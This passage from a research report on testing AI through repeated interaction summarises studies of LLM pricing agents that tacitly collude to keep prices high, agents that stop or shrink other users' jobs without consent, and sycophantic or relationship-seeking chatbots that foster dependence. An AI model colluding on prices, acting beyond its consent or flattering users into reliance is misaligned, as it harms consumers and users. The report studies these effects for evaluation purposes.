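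Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that expects better business might be more willing to pay for the software. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. The method works if a headquarters decision affects a station's margins only by making the station more likely to adopt.

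In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did.

If the software helped stations estimate demand or cut costs, stations without competitors should have gained too. The results fit weaker competition better. They don't show whether the software punished price cuts, since nobody forced a station to make one. Some stations may also be misclassified because the researchers had to infer adoption. A company that tried the software at one station in each two-station market would have found no effect, even if adoption by both would have raised margins considerably.

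### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid most of the learning time because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. The agents saw prices from up to 100 past periods and kept notes for themselves. They could not message each other, unlike the competing agents in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

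The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both asked for maximum long-run profit. The first repeated that goal, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and profits were close to monopoly level with the first. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, the agent with the second set earned more than its rival. The better instructions for a firm therefore depend on which ones its competitor uses.

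A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, and it answered no. That answer would pass a one-question test, but agents built on GPT-4 kept prices high without anyone mentioning collusion.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 such trials, this raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, so the plan wasn't the only change, but the opposite effects suggest that its content mattered.

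The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. With the first set of instructions, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents predicted a cut of about 1 cent in the next period, followed by smaller effects. Under the experiment's demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one period would gain about 2.8 in profit, then lose only about 1.1 from a response of that size. Fear of a price war may keep prices high even if the actual punishment would be too mild to justify that fear. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and agents might respond more strongly to a sudden, deliberate cut. Forcing an agent to make such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would settle whether they do.

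Later experiments found that high prices depend heavily on the other sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead they instructed the agents to look.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
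| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Markups range from 3% to 36% in markets that include a patient agent, so testing the agent in one market would not predict its effect in another. The Q-learning result is less conclusive than the others because those runs lasted 1,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

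Bichler and colleagues found that the software around a model also affects pricing. Agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries and revised a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved toward competitive prices. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back customers. An average price would not show this cycle. Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several products to supply.

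### When every user has a separate agent

Agents can also interfere with each other when they share a budget or a calendar. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, where the users' requests competed for a scarce resource but left room for compromise. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

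In the first setting, researchers shared a budget of AI tokens too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers had to get corrections approved before a software release. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows results for teams whose agents could message one another, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
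|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one user had a special request. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages did even worse with the token budget, reaching 7% and 2%. At the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages.

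The failures had different causes. With the token budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a group score alone would make this conduct look good.

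In the fourth setting, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

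Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse, and part of the gap came from poor communication and unclear procedures. Still, tests of one agent serving one user would have missed these problems. Each run started from scratch, so the study doesn't show what happens when the same agents meet repeatedly. By the folk theorem, a shared history could support either cooperation or lasting retaliation.

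Agents that all draw the same sensible conclusion can do badly as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, A and B, after learning that another agent had succeeded at A. The paper's figures imply that A could complete six jobs and B two. A test of one agent would reward choosing A every time, but when all nine chose A, they completed only six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen A at random with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

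### Habits that a temporary payment exposed

People's past behavior can affect their later choices even when no rival or threat is involved. Economists call it *habit formation* when consuming something today increases demand for it tomorrow. Two people may spend the same time on social media every day, but one decides afresh each day while the other continues partly because of yesterday's use. Their usage records look the same until something interrupts their use.

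Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) created such an interruption in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The researchers continued tracking use after the payments ended.

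| Period | Reduction in daily use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

About 36% of the measured reduction came after the payments ended. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate as between the last two periods, that share would approach half. Habit formation explains this pattern well, although some people may also have deleted apps or found other things to do.

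Participants predicted the later reduction accurately. Yet when they learned about the payments three weeks in advance, they cut back beforehand by only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully take their habits into account. People can evidently know about a habit and still ignore it when deciding what to do today.

A second randomized treatment let people set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override at once. This cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use, though they weren't paid to. The researchers take this as evidence of self-control problems, in which people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, and including this effect, the researchers estimate from their model that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of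 use a day in the long run, or 31% of the total.

The 31% figure is less certain than the measured reductions because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The participants also volunteered through online advertisements, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. Allcott and colleagues did not model how one person's use affects other people's, and this influence could make the total effect larger.

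### Choosing what to disturb and how long to watch

In the studies with forced price cuts, replaced plans and temporary payments, economists change one thing and watch what follows, because undisturbed behavior can fit many different strategies. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI testing needs more of this. A fixed benchmark doesn't react to the system it measures, so they propose testing against people, institutions and programs that adapt.

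The tester still has to choose the right disturbance. Calvano and colleagues could check all 225 combinations of past prices, and in 92% of sessions the algorithms returned to their usual prices from every one. Testing every possible history is impractical for an agent with notes and a long message history, so testers can try only some disturbances.

They also have to observe behavior for long enough. The Q-learning algorithms usually finished punishing within seven periods, while the effect of the social media payments was still visible in the final three weeks of measurement. If Allcott and colleagues had stopped measuring when the payments ended, they could not have distinguished a habit from an ordinary response to money.

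## Studies that follow people who use AI repeatedly

An AI system with no memory of past conversations can still have lasting effects, because its users remember them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *interaction harms* for damage that builds up over repeated conversations. In its main example, a college student talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes standard safety tests, but the conversations gradually change how the student makes decisions and make the student emotionally dependent. In another example, someone relies on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off getting professional help.

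A tester can recognize toxic or illegal content by reading a reply, but not dependence, because dependence is a change in the reader. The same comforting reply may help one person through a bad evening and be the fiftieth that another person has received that week.

### Proposed tests and practical obstacles

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues propose tests that start from a realistic reason for using the system, such as getting advice or delegating a task. Testers would then measure effects on the person, such as changes in beliefs and mood and whether the person follows the system's advice. Records of real conversations are plentiful, but companies hold most of them, and the records rarely establish what caused a change. Experiments with volunteers can establish causes but are expensive and may expose people to the harm under study. Simulated users avoid that risk but may not behave like real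 people.

These studies are expensive. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, offered each participant $100 for completing a month-long trial, or about $98,000 for the 981 people in the final sample. That is more than twice the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' automated runs. Detecting small effects also requires large samples. As a rule of thumb, a simple comparison needs about 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per group to detect 0.1.

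Long studies also fall behind the technology, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time a six-month study ends. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Their results still matter if newer models share the behavior they studied, excessive agreement with the user.

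Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest saving time by using quick automated tests to check new models for behaviors that experiments have already linked to effects on people. The behavior then serves as a surrogate for the effect and has the same weakness as the surrogates that online platforms use. A new model could pass the test but foster dependence in some other way.

### A month of daily conversations

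Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or other events could explain both changes.

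Among people with equal daily use, those who used either voice mode ended the month slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People given personal topics ended the month 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose any topic.

Adjusting for daily use weakens these comparisons because voice led people to talk longer. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Among people who talked for six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. This loses part of the benefit of random assignment, which makes groups alike before the experiment begins.

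In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They added a fixed pattern to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B at five different strengths, producing five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

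In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed in a little over two more weeks. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, which in this case would have overstated the long-run appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

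Attachment did not fade in the same way. Relationship-seeking versions made participants about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and raised their stated interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points. These versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to stop. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person shows this pattern.

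"Dependency" is a strong word for this evidence. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may just have been sorry that a pleasant, paid study was ending.

A parallel trial gave 1,506 other people one conversation and questioned them a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, whereas a month of conversations raised that belief by about 5 points. Repetition may explain the difference, but so may timing, because the single-conversation group answered after a month without the chatbot, while the others answered right after their last session. Questioning the daily users again a month later would help separate the two explanations.

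### Flattery, advice and the next choice of partner

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with chatbots had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). They also preferred friends and family over the chatbot for advice less strongly, by 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

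The researchers reset the chatbots after every conversation, so any cumulative change was in the users. Users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew fastest in the affirmed group. The shift in advice preferences appeared early and persisted, so a much shorter trial that asked about friends and family might have detected it.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. A company that chose its model by this test would have picked the one that left users less satisfied with other people. But the effects were small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could be harmful.

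Even one conversation can influence whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, versus 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues also analyzed the MIT and OpenAI trial and found that preferences shifted toward AI only when conversations turned personal. This analysis used the trial's original 981 participants, so it adds a new outcome but does not independently replicate the trial.

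### Assigned use and chosen use

In that trial, the researchers chose the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for earlier levels of each. The difference in loneliness was about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of daily use. Long conversations may make people lonelier, or some other event, such as a breakup in the second week, may make people both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

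Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

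Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had held ChatGPT accounts longer. If long daily use caused the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed, heavy users might be expected to benefit most. The finding doesn't rule out harm from long daily use, though, since participants estimated their own usage and everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

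The loneliness result is also statistically fragile (p = 0.03), and the sample was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to help them. The study admitted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

A survey taken at one time can show that AI use and loneliness are associated, but not which causes the other. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few seem to have had AI as their only friend. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may seek out AI friends,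 AI friends may make people lonelier, or a third cause, such as moving to a new city, may do both. A larger survey would measure the association more precisely but wouldn't separate these explanations.

Following the same people over time shows which change came first, but something else may still have caused both changes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, only 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a small randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming. However, a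 trial of that size with two equal groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is at least twice the size of the main effects in the larger trials.

### Who stays until the end

Participants who leave a long study can distort its results. The table includes *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of personalized relationship advice.

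| Trial | Length | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 39% of 2,539 enrolled |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 91% of 1,996 who began conversations |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 86% in the two-week group, 74% in the one-day group |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 90% of 1,107 who completed the first session |

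Fang and colleagues excluded participants for several reasons, including skipping three days in a row. Their results therefore describe people willing to chat almost every day for a month. Participants who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have dropped out.

A different problem in the deactivation study is that more people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group. The two-week group was offered an $80 bonus to stay, while the one-day group was offered $5.71. For dropout to account for the whole effect, the change in loneliness among the additional people who left the one-day group would have had to differ from the change among those who stayed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. That is a large difference, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, though it could have enlarged or reduced it.

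### Skills with and without AI

Repeated use can also change what people are able to do without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

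This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. The rate with the software, 25.3%, was also lower than before its introduction. A change in workload or patients could explain this, although doctors who had become less attentive might also have done worse with the software. Only 19 doctors, all experienced, performed the procedures, so the study is weak evidence of how doctors in general would respond. Introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics first, and at the others later, would give much stronger evidence.

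Randomized trials show that the design of an AI affects how much students learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints designed with teachers, or no AI. Both chatbots raised practice scores, the ordinary one by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those without AI.

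AI has also improved learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in class. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tests came right after each lesson, so they don't show how much students retained. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study in Nigeria, students who attended six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a comparison group. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from additional teaching time.

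### Chatbots that start out equal

None of these trials selected chatbots that users rated equally after one conversation and then followed them over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants found the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions about equally helpful, and the versions differed little in coherence, but they differed by 11 points in engagingness from the first day. The affirming and neutral chatbots in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' trial also differed from the start in how well users felt understood.

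Comparing chatbots with and without memory is closer to this report's question, because neither has anything to recall in the first conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. After a month, memory had made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. But people whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more like a friend (3 points) and had a stronger impression that AI is conscious (4.5 points).

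Akbulut and colleagues compared two similar chatbots, one with memory and one without, over five days. Users felt equally close to both after the first session, and closeness then grew at about the same rate. In an exploratory analysis, however, the number of personal details users revealed rose faster with the memory version. The two were not perfectly matched at the start, since users were less inclined to follow the memory version's advice even in the first session, when it had no memories. This may be because its standing instructions on personalization differed.

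Kirk and colleagues' design may already include a better-matched pair. Engagingness rose with warmth up to a moderate level and then fell, so people could rate a mildly warm version and a very warm one as equally engaging after one conversation. Researchers could find two such versions in a short pilot, check that they also match on helpfulness and mood, and randomly assign people to use one of them for several months.
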